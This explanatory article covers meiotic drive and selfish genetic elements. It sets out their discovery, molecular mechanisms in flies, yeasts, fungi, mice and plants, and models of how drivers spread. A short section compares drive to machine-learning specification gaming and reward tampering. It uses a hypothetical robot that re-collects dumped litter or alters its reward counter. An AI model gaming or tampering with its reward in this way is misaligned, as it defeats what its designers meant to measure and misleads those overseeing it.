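# Meiotic drive and selfish genetic elements as gaming of natural selection

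## What is a fair share of inheritance, and what does it mean for a gene to cheat?

When a parent carries two different versions of a gene, each version normally goes to half of the offspring. In meiotic drive, one version goes to more than half. That version can become common without helping the organism, and often while harming it. Geneticists have found such genes in plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, a review by Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026). Biologists routinely say that these genes "cheat". A stretch of DNA has no aims, so the word means only that they reach more than half of the offspring.

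### The fair half

A gene is a stretch of DNA at a particular place on a chromosome, one of the long DNA molecules in a cell's nucleus. Animals and plants mostly carry their chromosomes in matching pairs, one from each parent, so they have two copies of most genes. The copies may differ. NHGRI's *Allele*, a glossary entry from the US genome institute, defines an allele as one of two or more versions of the DNA sequence at a given location. An organism is a homozygote at that location if its two alleles are identical and a heterozygote if they differ. Drive can only happen in heterozygotes, because a homozygote has no second allele to lose out.

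Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs and sperm (together, gametes) and, in fungi, spores. A cell with paired chromosomes copies its DNA once and then divides twice, producing four cells that each have one chromosome from every pair. In a heterozygote, two of the four normally carry one allele and two carry the other. In males, all four usually become sperm. In females, only one usually becomes the egg and the other three, the polar bodies, don't develop further, so the egg should be equally likely to contain either allele. Either way, a heterozygote has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each allele to a given child (NHS Genomics Education glossary). Segregation is fair when each of the heterozygote's two alleles reaches half of its functional eggs, sperm or spores.

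Suppose a heterozygote carries an allele D and an ordinary allele, and mates with a partner that has two ordinary alleles. Any offspring with D must have inherited it from the heterozygote. Fair segregation predicts that about 50 out of 100 offspring will carry D. Chance variation makes counts such as 45 or 57 unsurprising, but it would produce a count below 40 or above 60 in only about one such family in thirty, and 70 or more in about four in 100,000.

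Let D be a driver, and let m, its transmission share, be the fraction of the heterozygote's offspring that inherit it. Transmission is fair when m = 1/2. When m = 0.7, 70 of 100 offspring inherit D, and when m = 1, called complete drive, all 100 do. Real drivers cover much of this range. Presgraves and colleagues give about 70% to 83% for an abnormal chromosome in maize when the heterozygote is the female parent, and 90% to 100% for a variant of chromosome 17 in house mice when the heterozygote is the father.

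Fair inheritance matters because it makes an allele's success depend on its organism's success. An allele that always goes to half of the offspring can leave more copies only if its carriers have more surviving offspring, so alleles that help their carriers tend to spread and alleles that hurt them tend to become rarer. Drive weakens this dependence because a driver can gain copies without its carrier surviving or reproducing any better. For example, a heterozygote with ten offspring might pass a driver to nine of them instead of five.

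The geneticist James Crow compared Mendel's rules to a well-designed experiment. He wrote that inheritance tests each gene fairly and in many combinations, but that the arrangement is "in constant danger of subversion by cheaters". *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)* (Zanders and Malik, 2015) uses the remark as its epigraph. Barry Ganetzky, who spent decades studying a driver in fruit flies, writes in American Scientist's *Tracking Down a Cheating Gene* (2000) that equal representation in the gametes guarantees that selection acts equally on competing genes.

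Drivers are a type of selfish genetic element, a stretch of DNA that raises its own transmission without raising, and often while lowering, its carrier's fitness (success in surviving and reproducing). Presgraves and colleagues sort these elements by two broad ways of increasing their transmission. Transposable elements insert extra copies of themselves at new places in the genome, while drivers stay where they are and disable or outcompete the gametes that lack them. A suppressor is a gene elsewhere in the genome that reduces or abolishes drive. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* explains that natural selection can favour suppressors because drive harms the organism and the rest of its genome.

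Richard Dawkins set the terms for using the word "selfish" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He allowed talk of genes as if they had conscious aims, so long as one could always translate the "sloppy language" back into respectable terms (quoted in Ågren and Clark, *Selfish genetic elements*, 2018). A "selfish" driver is easy to translate as an allele with m above 1/2.

### How geneticists came upon the exceptions

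In 1925 the Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson started laboratory cultures from 19 female fruit flies caught in a forest near Moscow (Ferree and Barbash 2007, *Distorted Sex Ratios*). Most cultures had about as many sons as daughters, but a few did not. One group contained 87 females and 7 males.

Two of the 19 wild females carried a gene on the X chromosome that caused the imbalance. Gershenson (1928) reported in *A new sex-ratio abnormality in Drosophila obscura* that males with this gene had about 96% daughters. Female flies have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y, so a father passes his X to his daughters and his Y to his sons. An excess of daughters therefore means that more of his offspring inherited his X than his Y. If we treat the X and Y as the two alleles of a heterozygote, m is about 0.96.

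Gershenson concluded that most of the sperm with a Y never took part in fertilisation, having ruled out that sons were conceived in normal numbers and then died, or that male embryos were turning into females. The bias therefore arises before the offspring exist, so differences in survival between sons and daughters cannot explain it. Gershenson also saw where such a gene might lead. Ågren and Clark note that if it makes females ever more common, the population may run out of males and die out. Almost a century later, *Disentangling sex-ratio meiotic drive in Drosophila a century after its original discovery* returned to the same species and identified a candidate for the driving gene, as well as a candidate suppressor, which had not been part of the 1928 account.

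Presgraves and colleagues also list a 1927 mouse paper by Dobrovolskaia-Zavadskaia and Kobozieff among the first descriptions of drive, which seems to give it too much credit. According to *Three new t-haplotypes of Mus musculus reveal structural similarities*, the pair discovered T, a mutation that shortens the tail. The alleles that drive are the t-alleles, which geneticists could later detect because mice with both T and a t-allele have no tail.

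The maize case also began with work on something else. Marcus Rhoades was using an odd version of chromosome 10, found in maize from the southwestern United States, to measure how often a gene for kernel colour became separated from the end of the chromosome. Birchler (2016), in *Marcus Rhoades on preferential segregation in maize*, calls this mapping task "pedestrian". But the odd chromosome went into more than 70% of the ovules, the structures in which a plant's eggs form, rather than the 50% predicted by random segregation.

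Like the fly work, *Preferential segregation in maize* (Rhoades, 1942) ruled out other explanations for the bias. Ovules with the normal chromosome were not aborting, and the products of meiosis were not competing to become the egg. That leaves the meiotic division itself as the source of the bias. The abnormal chromosome had an advantage only through the female side of the plant. Pollen grains carrying it competed poorly against grains with the normal chromosome.

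None of this yet amounted to a general idea. Ågren and Clark credit the earliest clear statement of one to the Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren, who was writing about B chromosomes. These are extra chromosomes that only some individuals of a species have, and they are not needed for survival or reproduction. Botanists had been debating their function. *Parasitic nature of extra fragment chromosomes* (Östergren, 1945) proposed that in many cases they have no use to the plant and lead "an exclusively parasitic existence". To persist, they "need only be useful to themselves". A B chromosome has no ordinary allele opposite it, so the rule of the fair half does not strictly apply to it, but Östergren's argument does not depend on that rule. By his reasoning, a piece of DNA may be common because of how it is transmitted, and a benefit to the organism is only one possible explanation.

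In 1956 Yuichiro Hiraizumi, a graduate student in Crow's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin, ran almost the same cross as the one with D described above while looking for genes that affect viability. Hiraizumi mated white-eyed female fruit flies to red-eyed males. Each male had one chromosome from wild flies, with the normal genes for red eyes, and one from a laboratory strain, with mutations for white. Half of the offspring should have had red eyes, but in a few matings all the offspring did, American Scientist reports. Geneticists named the wild chromosome Segregation Distorter and have since found it at a frequency of roughly 3% to 5% in nearly every natural population of the species.

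Sandler and Novitski (1957) named the whole phenomenon a year later in *Meiotic drive as an evolutionary force*. They pointed out that allele frequencies stay constant from one generation to the next only if heterozygotes produce both kinds of gamete equally, and suggested the term "meiotic drive" for cases where the mechanics of the meiotic divisions upset that equality. They distinguished drive from cases in which sperm or pollen with a poor gene performs worse. They considered those cases ordinary selection, acting on gametes instead of whole organisms, because unlike drive they depend on what the genes in the gamete do. They admitted that the two could be hard to tell apart in practice without a close study of the chromosomes.

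By that standard, Hiraizumi's flies are hard to classify, because their meiosis is normal and the damage happens afterwards, while the sperm mature. Ågren and Clark therefore say that Segregation Distorter is not, strictly speaking, meiotic drive. *Veni, vidi, vici*, a review of drivers in yeast, limits the 1957 term even further, to bias towards the one egg in female meiosis. Most geneticists have instead broadened the term. According to American Scientist, the definition had widened by 2000 to include any alteration of meiosis, or of the later production of gametes, that favours one variant. The broader definition is more useful for asking why drivers spread, because an allele can reach 90% of the offspring whether the bias arises during meiosis or a few days later.

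### Selfish DNA

The idea reached a wide audience in 1980 through two papers published back to back in *Nature*, which addressed a different puzzle, why some species have so much DNA. Salamanders and lilies can have as much as 20 times the DNA found in humans, and it seemed implausible that a salamander needs 20 times as many different genes. *Selfish DNA* (Orgel and Crick, 1980) proposed that much of the excess does nothing for the organism. It defined selfish DNA, in its purest form, as DNA that spreads by forming additional copies of itself within the genome and makes no specific contribution to the phenotype, the organism's observable traits. The paper compared its spread to that of "a not-too-harmful parasite". Selection against any one piece would be weak. If the loss of fitness is proportional to length, 1,000 unneeded base pairs in a genome of a billion lower fitness by about one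 part in a million.

The companion paper, by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, was more about what counts as an explanation. *Quote of the day* (White, 2012) reproduces a passage in which they observe that cells are themselves environments where DNA sequences replicate, mutate and evolve. If a sequence has evolved a way to survive better within cells, "no additional (phenotypic) explanation for its origin or continued existence is required". They were criticizing a habit of assuming that DNA must be there because it helps the organism.

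The 1980 definition fits drivers rather badly, because a driver need not multiply within the genome, and one that destroys half of a male's sperm certainly affects the phenotype. But the 1980 argument that a transmission advantage can be enough to explain a gene's presence still applies to drivers. The broader term "selfish genetic element", which covers drivers and transposable elements, dates from a 1988 review by John Werren and colleagues.

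### Why drive is easy to miss

For most of the century after Gershenson's flies, biologists treated drivers as curiosities. Presgraves and colleagues think this was a mistake, and that drive will prove more common than even the known cases suggest. Geneticists first found the drivers that were easy to detect, because they skew the sex ratio, sit next to a gene with a visible effect such as eye colour, or kill spores in a pattern that shows under the microscope. A driver on an ordinary chromosome without such a marker nearby would go unnoticed, and so would a weak one.

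Some drivers are cryptic, meaning that they cause no observable bias in a population. Either every member has two copies of the driver, so there are no heterozygotes in which a bias could appear, or a suppressor has silenced the driver, so heterozygotes segregate fairly. Cryptic drivers tend to be discovered only when someone crosses two populations or species, which can pair the driver with a chromosome that is still susceptible or separate it from its suppressor.

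This is a good argument that the known cases are an undercount, but it doesn't show how large the undercount is, and no existing survey of genomes does either. Some recent evidence also suggests an undercount. Geneticists had long regarded *Stellate*, a genetic system in the most intensively studied fruit fly, as the relic of a sex-ratio driver that suppressors had largely shut down. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* describes new genetic work by McCormick and Clark indicating that *Stellate* is probably still driving in wild populations.

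### The comparison with machine learning

Engineers who train AI systems face a broadly similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score called the reward. Training then adjusts the system's policy, the mapping from situations to actions, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Specification gaming is scoring well on the designers' measure without doing what they meant it to measure. For example, a robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it picks up might tip out its bin and collect the same litter again. Reward tampering is raising the reward by interfering with the process that produces, transmits or records it, as the robot would if it altered the counter. A driver, too, raises its own count by interfering with the process that passes alleles to the next generation. Is drive then evolution's counterpart of reward tampering, if the test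 is the trait's selected-effect function (the past effect that explains why the trait is there now) and intentions play no part? And how closely do the suppressors that evolve against drivers resemble the defences that engineers build into training?

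## How does a driver get into more than half of the offspring?

A heterozygote starts meiosis with equal numbers of driver and ordinary alleles. The driver can then get into more than half of the offspring in two ways. Gametes with the ordinary allele may fail, as they do in some male flies and mice and in the spores of some fungi. Or the driver's chromosome may end up in the egg more than half the time, as it does in maize, monkeyflowers and female mice.

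### Disabling sperm that carry a target

Segregation Distorter (SD), the chromosome from Hiraizumi's 1956 crosses, damages sperm in the testes of male fruit flies. The damage requires both a gene on the SD chromosome, called *Sd*, and a target, a block of repeated DNA called Responder near the middle of chromosome 2. This block is usually long on an ordinary chromosome 2, while SD chromosomes have almost none of it.

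*Sd* is an incomplete extra copy of the gene for RanGAP, an enzyme that works at the pores of the nucleus and helps move proteins through them. Herbette, Wei and colleagues (2021) explain in *Distinct spermiogenic phenotypes underlie sperm elimination* that the *Sd* version lacks one end. It still works as an enzyme, but it is found in the wrong part of the cell. According to Gingell and McLean (2020), in *A Protamine Knockdown Mimics the Function of Sd in Drosophila melanogaster*, it enters the nucleus, traps a partner protein there and disrupts the import of other proteins.

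A maturing sperm depends on that import. In most cells DNA winds around proteins called histones. A fly sperm replaces nearly all of its histones with protamines, which pack the DNA much more tightly and help give the nucleus its needle shape. In an SD male this exchange fails in the sperm that have the ordinary chromosome, and the severity depends on the length of the Responder block, which is made of repeats about 120 base pairs long. Chromosomes with more than 2,000 repeats are extremely sensitive, those with 700 to 1,000 vary, and those with fewer than about 200 are insensitive. SD chromosomes have about 20 or fewer.

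Herbette and colleagues compared two kinds of heterozygous male. Both passed SD to more than 99% of their offspring, but the ordinary chromosome had a block of roughly 2,800 to 3,800 repeats in one kind and about 1,000 in the other. Fly sperm mature in bundles of 64, so 32 in each bundle had the ordinary chromosome. In the males with the longer block, those sperm took up too little protamine and nearly all died early. On average, fewer than one of the 32 reached the seminal vesicle, where the male stores sperm. In the males with the shorter block, about 20 of the 32 reached it. Most of them looked normal, but their DNA was packed too loosely, and they almost never fertilised an egg.

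When the researchers swapped the SD chromosomes between the two kinds of male, the pattern stayed with the ordinary chromosome. Herbette and colleagues propose that above about 2,000 repeats, the packing is so poor that a quality check in the testis removes the sperm. These results show that SD can get almost the same transmission share by leaving its rivals alive but useless as by "killing" them, the term geneticists usually use.

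It is still unclear how a misplaced transport enzyme makes one stretch of repeats so hard to pack. A shortage of protamine may contribute. Herbette and colleagues cite experiments in which reducing protamine caused distortion in males without *Sd*, as long as they had the other components of the SD chromosome. *Defective transcription of AAGAG satellite DNA causes sex-ratio meiotic drive in Drosophila* speculates that the faulty RanGAP may also keep out proteins that normally prepare the Responder repeats for packing. Dox, a driver in a related fly, also seems to interfere with packing, since Presgraves and colleagues report that it probably encodes a protamine.

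The damage becomes visible after meiosis, but some evidence suggests, though not all of it agrees, that the critical stage comes before, when the driver and its rival are still in the same cell. If so, every sperm is exposed to the effects of *Sd*, including those that inherit it. A sperm is protected if its own chromosome has few Responder repeats.

*Sd* destroys itself if it is on the same chromosome as its sensitive target, a long Responder block. A crossover, an exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, can put them together. If the male's other chromosome 2 has a short block, the sperm with *Sd* fail, so *Sd* gets into fewer than half of his offspring (m < 1/2), and m may approach 0. If the other chromosome also has a long block, both halves of the sperm suffer and the male may have few offspring. *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene* (Navarro-Dominguez,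 Chang and colleagues, 2022) calls this combination a "suicide" haplotype (a haplotype is a set of alleles on one chromosome). *Sd* can spread only with an insensitive Responder on the same chromosome, and many SD chromosomes have inversions, flipped segments that make crossovers rarer.

Even that pair is sometimes not enough. SD-Mal, the most common SD chromosome in Africa, also has two overlapping inversions. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues bred flies carrying only parts of this chromosome. After a correction for differences in survival, chromosomes with both *Sd* and the inversions reached 96–98% of the offspring. Chromosomes with *Sd* but not the inversions reached 51%, indistinguishable from the fair 50%. Something in or very near the inverted region must be essential for drive, but it has not been identified.

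SD reduces male fertility. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) gave each male two females and counted offspring over 12 days. SD males had about 104 offspring each, compared with about 225 for SD males that also had a strong suppressor. Inheriting two SD chromosomes can be lethal, as it is with most SD-Mal chromosomes.

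The same counts give a rough idea of what SD gains. The unsuppressed males passed it to nearly all of their offspring, about 104, while the suppressed males typically passed it to about 55%, or roughly 124. In this experiment, disabling the rival sperm raised SD's share by cutting the number of offspring with the ordinary chromosome from about 100 to almost none, but it didn't increase SD's total. The total could rise if a male has more sperm than he needs, because SD sperm could then fertilise eggs that the rival sperm would otherwise have reached.

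### Poison for all spores, antidote for some

A rival chromosome can escape SD by having few Responder repeats. The *wtf* genes of fission yeast need no such target. When two yeast cells mate, the fused cell goes through meiosis and makes four spores. If the fused cell has one copy of a *wtf* driver, two spores inherit the gene and two do not. All four are exposed to a poison, but only the two with the gene have enough antidote to survive. *Veni, vidi, vici* reports no spore death or biased transmission when the fused cell has two copies of the same *wtf* driver or none.

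A single gene called *wtf4* makes both the poison and the antidote, as researchers showed by engineering versions that separated the two functions. The cell can start reading the gene at either of two points, and the later start gives a shorter protein, the poison. The segments that cross the cell's membranes are identical in the two proteins, which differ only at the front end. *Ubiquitination-mediated Golgi-to-endosome sorting determines the toxin-antidote duality* traces their opposite effects to how the cell sorts them. The sorting depends on tags of ubiquitin, a small protein that cells attach to other proteins to direct their transport or disposal.

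Nuckolls, Mok and colleagues (2020) found in *The wtf4 meiotic driver utilizes controlled protein aggregation* that the selective killing involves controlled clumping of proteins. They also found that the *wtf4* proteins work outside spore formation, and even in baker's yeast, a distant relative. This suggests the poison acts on something basic to both species. *Functional constraints of wtf killer meiotic drivers* describes a broader pattern in which unrelated killer drivers have repeatedly exploited processes that many organisms share.

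If the antidote reached all four spores, all four would survive and transmission would be fair. *S. pombe wtf drivers use dual transcriptional regulation and selective protein exclusion* attributes the bias to separate control of the gene's two transcripts and to the exclusion of protein from some spores. Every surviving spore can then carry the driver, but up to half of the heterozygote's spores die. Here, too, the driver directly gains only a larger share of the surviving spores, because two of the four would have carried it anyway.

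Combining both functions in one gene avoids the problem that crossovers cause for *Sd*. *A large gene family in fission yeast encodes spore killers* contrasts *wtf* genes with SD and the mouse t-haplotype, whose essential components are in separate places and therefore vulnerable to recombination. All four *wtf* drivers covered in *Veni, vidi, vici* still caused drive after researchers moved them elsewhere in the yeast genome.

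The *Spok* genes of *Podospora*, a genus of filamentous fungi, work the same way. Presgraves and colleagues describe a toxin that diffuses to all the developing spores and an antidote that stays in the spores that carry the gene. In a cross between a strain with a given *Spok* gene and one without it, the spore sac ends up with two spores instead of four. At least one of these genes, *Spok1*, also works in two other fungi. *A Natural Fungal Gene Drive Enacts Killing via DNA Disruption* identifies DNA damage as the means of killing.

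*Spok2*, *Spok3* and *Spok4* act independently, so the antidote from one gives no protection from the poison of another. A strain with *Spok2* and *Spok3* can therefore kill spores that have only *Spok2*. *Combinations of Spok genes create multiple meiotic drivers in Podospora* (Vogan, Ament-Velásquez and colleagues, 2019) shows that combinations of these genes explain the types of spore killer that geneticists had already identified by crossing strains, and create a killing hierarchy within the population.

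*Podospora* also has a driver, *het-s*, that does depend on a rival allele. *Genes That Bias Mendelian Segregation* explains that the *het-s* protein can form clumps, and that spores die when these meet the soluble protein from the rival allele. A *Spok* gene needs no particular rival protein and can kill spores that have nothing at the corresponding place. The same paper notes that *Spok* genes do not appear to benefit the fungus.

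### Slowing all the sperm and rescuing half

The t-haplotype of house mice also harms all of a male's sperm and protects those that carry it, but the unprotected sperm survive. It is a variant stretch of about 40 million base pairs on chromosome 17. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, a heterozygous male makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the t-haplotype. Yet nearly all of his offspring inherit it, because the sperm without it swim badly. Heterozygous females pass it to about half of their offspring.

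At least four genes in the t-haplotype, called distorters, cause the harm by upsetting the signals that control the sperm's tail. They become active before meiosis, and developing sperm are joined by bridges through which their contents can mix, so the distorters affect all the sperm. Another t-haplotype gene protects the t-sperm by making an altered form of SMOK, an enzyme involved in the tail's beating. This enzyme appears late and does not diffuse through the bridges, so only t-sperm have it, and it partly restores their swimming.

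Amaral and Herrmann (2021) tested this account in *RAC1 controls progressive movement and competitiveness of mammalian spermatozoa*. All four known distorters encode regulators of one family of signalling proteins, and at least one acts specifically on a member called RAC1. Sperm from males with two t-haplotypes had far more active RAC1 than sperm from ordinary males, and sperm from heterozygotes were in between. The researchers then used fine glass tubes to pick out 109 sperm from heterozygotes that swam well and 117 that swam poorly, and determined which chromosome each had. The good swimmers more often had the t-haplotype, and the poor ones the ordinary chromosome.

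Among 219 sperm from samples treated with a low dose of a drug that inhibits RAC1, swimming no longer depended significantly on which chromosome the sperm carried. Reducing RAC1 activity was enough to let the ordinary sperm catch up, which is good evidence that excessive activity holds them back. High doses made the sperm swim worse again, so they seem to swim best at an intermediate level of RAC1 activity.

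The t-sperm swim better than the ordinary sperm of the same male. *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus* points out that they swim no better than sperm from a male without the t-haplotype. Carriers can lose fertility as a result. About half as many sperm reach the female's oviducts when she mates with a heterozygote as when she mates with an ordinary male.

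Amaral and Herrmann also help explain why males with two t-haplotypes are sterile even though all of their sperm have the protective enzyme. RAC1 is so active in these males that their sperm quickly stop moving. The enzyme can protect sperm against the distorters from one t-haplotype but is evidently too weak against two sets. Many mice with two t-haplotypes die before adulthood, because most t-haplotypes also carry mutations that kill an animal with two copies of the same variant.

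### Winning the place in the egg

Female meiosis produces only one egg, so a driver can get into that egg more than half the time without making any gamete fail. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* (Clark and Akera, 2021) sets out three conditions for this. The products of meiosis must have unequal fates, the two competing chromosomes must differ, and something in the cell must physically distinguish the side that will become the egg. Without that physical difference, even an unusually fast chromosome would go to the wrong side as often as the right one.

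Ab10, the abnormal maize chromosome that Rhoades studied, has several huge arrays of repeated DNA called knobs. It also has genes for kinesins, motor proteins that travel along the fibres of the spindle, the structure that separates chromosomes. According to a University of Georgia account of research led by the geneticist Kelly Dawe, these particular kinesins come only from Ab10. They attach to the knobs and pull them along the spindle. Presgraves and colleagues add that Ab10 has two kinesins, each of which works on its own type of knob repeat.

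The bias depends on how the knobs pass through both divisions of meiosis:

1. Each chromosome has already copied itself and so consists of two strands. A crossover between Ab10 and the normal chromosome can leave each of them with one knobbed strand and one strand without a knob.
2. The first division separates the two chromosomes, so each of the resulting cells gets one strand of each kind.
3. In the second division the strands separate, and the kinesins pull the knobbed strand quickly towards the outer pole.
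4. The four products lie in a row, and the egg comes from one at the end, where the knobbed strands have gone.

If there is no crossover, both knobbed strands go into the same cell at the first division. The kinesins then cannot favor one strand over the other, and Ab10 has the usual even chance. This helps to explain why its share is about 70% to 83% rather than 100%. If we assume for simplicity that the kinesins always succeed after a crossover, and c is the fraction of meioses with one, then Ab10's share is m = c + (1 − c)/2. The observed range would require c to be between 0.40 and 0.66. Plants with two copies of Ab10 produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen.

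Other drivers work at the centromere, the part of a chromosome where the cell builds the kinetochore, a protein structure that attaches the chromosome to the spindle. Clark and Akera review experiments on hybrids between mouse strains with "stronger" and "weaker" centromeres. The stronger centromeres had 6 to 10 times as much of a certain repeated DNA sequence and built larger kinetochores. Shortly before the first division, the stronger centromeres faced the egg side in 62% of cases.

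The mechanism depends on centromeres detaching from spindle fibres. The spindle moves towards the edge of the cell, where the polar body will form, and signals from that edge change the nearby fibres so that they hold less firmly. Larger kinetochores also attract more of the proteins that detach fibres. A strong centromere facing the edge is therefore especially likely to come loose, and the chromosome pair can then flip so that the strong centromere faces the egg side. Attachments there are more stable, so the pair is less likely to flip back.

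Experiments support both parts of this explanation. When researchers disrupted the signals from the edge, the two sides of the spindle no longer differed, and the strong centromeres lost their bias towards the egg. In another experiment, they raised the level of BUB1, a protein early in the detachment pathway, across the whole chromosome pair. This evened out the two centromeres and also removed the bias.

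Not every strong centromere may get into the egg this way. Clark and Akera describe another mouse hybrid in which the larger centromeres were already biased toward the egg side before the spindle had finished moving. *Centromeres drive and take a break* reports that these centromeres had more of the repeated DNA but less of one outer kinetochore protein. Whether drive harms the mice is also uncertain. One hypothesis is that very large kinetochores cause errors in cell division, but Clark and Akera note that a driving element can be neutral or even beneficial.

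Kinetochore size could also explain why chromosomes fused at their centromeres reach more than half of the eggs in one species and fewer than half in another. When a female carries both the fused chromosome and the two separate ones, the fused version goes to the egg in about 57% to 63% of cases in the fly *Drosophila americana*, but in only about 40% in house mice. In the mice, the separate chromosomes attract more kinetochore protein. If size is the explanation, the fused chromosomes should have the larger kinetochores in the flies, and Clark and Akera suggest testing this.

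A driver's share of the offspring can depend heavily on the rival chromosome. *Selfish chromosomal drive shapes recent centromeric histone evolution in monkeyflowers* (Finseth, Nelson and Fishman, 2021) describes a version of the yellow monkeyflower's chromosome 11, called *D*, whose driving centromere has greatly expanded arrays of a centromere repeat. In female meiosis, *D* gets into about 58% of eggs when paired with the usual chromosome of its own species, but more than 98% when paired with the chromosome of a related species, *Mimulus nasutus*.

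The rest of the genome also differs between those two crosses, so the competing chromosome might not be responsible for the difference. To check, Finseth and colleagues bred hybrid siblings with mixed backgrounds from the two species. The share of *D* was still 93% against the *M. nasutus* chromosome, compared with 73% against the one from its own species. They conclude that the competing chromosome causes most of the difference, and that genes elsewhere have a smaller effect. Plants with two copies of *D* lose 20% of their pollen viability and 14% to 23% of their seeds.

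### Copying more often, and travelling without a rival

Transposable elements increase their transmission by making extra copies of themselves, without having to displace another allele. Suppose an organism has one such element on one chromosome, and the element adds a copy to a different chromosome in the cells that will form gametes. Each copy still goes to half of the gametes, but three quarters of the gametes get at least one. With three copies on separate chromosomes, seven eighths do. At the element's original location m is still 1/2, so the ordinary allele there still reaches half of the offspring, whereas a driver's larger share always comes at the expense of the rival allele.

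Unlike drive, over-copying doesn't require a heterozygote, because an element present on both chromosomes of a pair can still insert copies elsewhere. It also does a different kind of harm from drive. Presgraves and colleagues note that the first known mobile elements, which Barbara McClintock discovered in maize, break chromosomes and cause mutations.

B chromosomes, the dispensable extra chromosomes that Östergren described as parasitic, are more like Ab10. Clark and Akera group them with female meiotic drive as examples of gonotaxis, movement towards the cells that produce the next generation. But a lone B chromosome has no partner chromosome to compete with. Even an ordinary chromosome can show a bias when it has no partner. In mice with only one X chromosome, the X goes towards the egg in about 60% of cases.

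The transmission shares in the table measure different things. Those for SD, the t-haplotype, Ab10 and the monkeyflower centromere are fractions of offspring, and those for the fungi are fractions of surviving spores. The mouse centromere figure is based on which way the chromosomes faced just before they separated.

| Driver | What it interferes with | Transmission share | Known cost to carriers |
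|---|---|---|---|
| SD (male fruit flies) | DNA packing in sperm with a long Responder block | 95–100% | About half as many offspring in one experiment; some versions are lethal in two copies |
| *wtf* genes (fission yeast) | Survival of spores without the gene | Up to 100% | Up to half of a heterozygote's spores |
| *Spok* genes (*Podospora*) | Survival of spores without the gene | Near 100% when killing is complete | About half of the spores in a cross |
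| t-haplotype (male house mice) | Swimming of sperm with the ordinary chromosome | 90–100% | Fewer sperm reach the oviducts; two copies cause male sterility or death |
| Ab10 (maize, female side) | Movement of chromosomes in the second division | About 70–83% | Two copies reduce seed production and pollen viability |
| Strong centromeres (female mice) | Attachment of chromosomes to the spindle | 62% | Not established |
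| *D* centromere (monkeyflower, female side) | Separation of chromosomes in the first division | 58% within the species; over 98% against *M. nasutus* | Two copies reduce pollen viability by 20% and seed set by 14–23% |

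## How can a gene spread while harming its carriers?

An active Segregation Distorter (SD) can halve the number of offspring a male fruit fly has. Natural selection usually removes alleles that do this much damage. Whether it removes a driver such as SD depends on how many offspring the carrier loses and how many of the remaining offspring inherit the driver.

### When a rare driver spreads

Suppose a driver appears in a large population of constant size, where mating is random. While the driver is rare, nearly every copy is in a heterozygote, because two carriers seldom mate with each other. Each offspring has two parents, so the average organism in such a population is a parent of two. If a carrier loses a fraction c of its offspring, it has 2(1 − c), and a fraction m of those inherit the driver. Each copy therefore leaves, on average,

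2m(1 − c)

copies in the next generation, and the driver spreads if this number exceeds 1. For an ordinary allele m is 1/2, so the expression reduces to 1 − c, and any cost at all makes the allele rarer.

For example, if a driver with m = 0.95 reduces its carriers' offspring by 40%, each copy leaves 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 1.14 copies, so the driver becomes 14% more common each generation. At that rate, it goes from one chromosome in 1,000 to one in 100 in about 18 generations. With fair transmission, the same allele would become 40% less common each generation.

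The condition can also be written as c < 1 − 1/(2m), which limits the share of offspring that carriers can lose if a rare driver is to spread. At m = 0.7 the limit is about 29%. Under complete drive it is 50%, so no driver that reduces its carriers' offspring by more than half can spread from rarity.

The same condition appears, in different symbols, in Scott and West's (2019) model in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. They also show that if one copy does as much harm as two, such a driver goes to fixation, meaning that every member of the population has two copies. With no heterozygotes left, the driver no longer gains anything from drive, but every organism is still harmed.

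Selection among competing versions of a driver can favor the more harmful one. While two versions are both rare, the one with the larger value of 2m(1 − c) grows faster. This value is 1.35 for a version with m = 0.75 and c = 0.10, and about 1.43 for one with m = 0.95 and c = 0.25, so the more harmful version spreads faster. Harm that brings no extra transmission is a disadvantage to the driver too, but Scott and West find that a stronger version invades as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra loss of offspring.

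Many drivers work in only one sex, so half of a rare driver's copies are in the sex with fair transmission. If the driver reduces fitness by c in both sexes, each copy leaves an average of (m + 1/2)(1 − c) copies, which makes the condition for spreading stricter. The driver in the example would leave only 1.45 × 0.6 = 0.87 and disappear. If the driver reduces fitness only in the sex in which it drives, the original condition applies, but the growth rate halves to 7%.

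### Two parts of the same change

The driver in the example becomes more common even though its carriers do badly. An equation that George Price published in 1970 splits such a change into a part due to the success of organisms and a part due to transmission. For the frequency p of an allele it reads

w̄Δp = Cov(w, q) + E(wΔq).

Here w is an organism's number of offspring relative to an ordinary organism's, and w̄ is the population average of w. An organism's q is the fraction of its two alleles that are drivers, so a heterozygote has q = 1/2. Its Δq is the fraction of drivers among the alleles it passes on, minus q.

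When the driver is rare, w̄ is close to 1 and heterozygotes make up about 2p of the population. The covariance is the average of wq minus the product of the averages of w and q, or about 2p × (1 − c) × 1/2 − p = −cp. The transmission term is 2p × (1 − c) × (m − 1/2) = (1 − c)(2m − 1)p. With m = 0.95 and c = 0.4, selection among organisms contributes −0.40p and biased transmission contributes +0.54p. The sum is +0.14p, the same 14% growth as before.

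Suppose 100 carriers have one copy of the driver each. If they reproduced as well as everyone else, they would have 200 offspring, and fair transmission would put the driver into 100 of them. Because the driver harms them, they have only 120 offspring. Fair transmission would put the driver into 60 of these, a loss of 40 copies. But the driver gets into 95% of the 120, or 114, so biased transmission adds 54 copies.

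The first term is positive only if organisms with the allele have more offspring than organisms without it. The second term is zero when transmission is fair (m = 1/2), whatever the allele does for the organism. So, apart from chance, a fairly transmitted allele can spread only if the first term is positive. When biologists say that a gene cheats, they mean that it is a driver that spreads with a negative first term and a positive second term. A driver could also help its carriers, making both terms positive.

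The exact split between transmission and selection depends on the order of the calculation. The version above counts the lost offspring first and applies the bias to those that remain. Applying the bias first is equally valid and gives +0.90p for transmission and −0.76p for selection. The total and the signs are the same.

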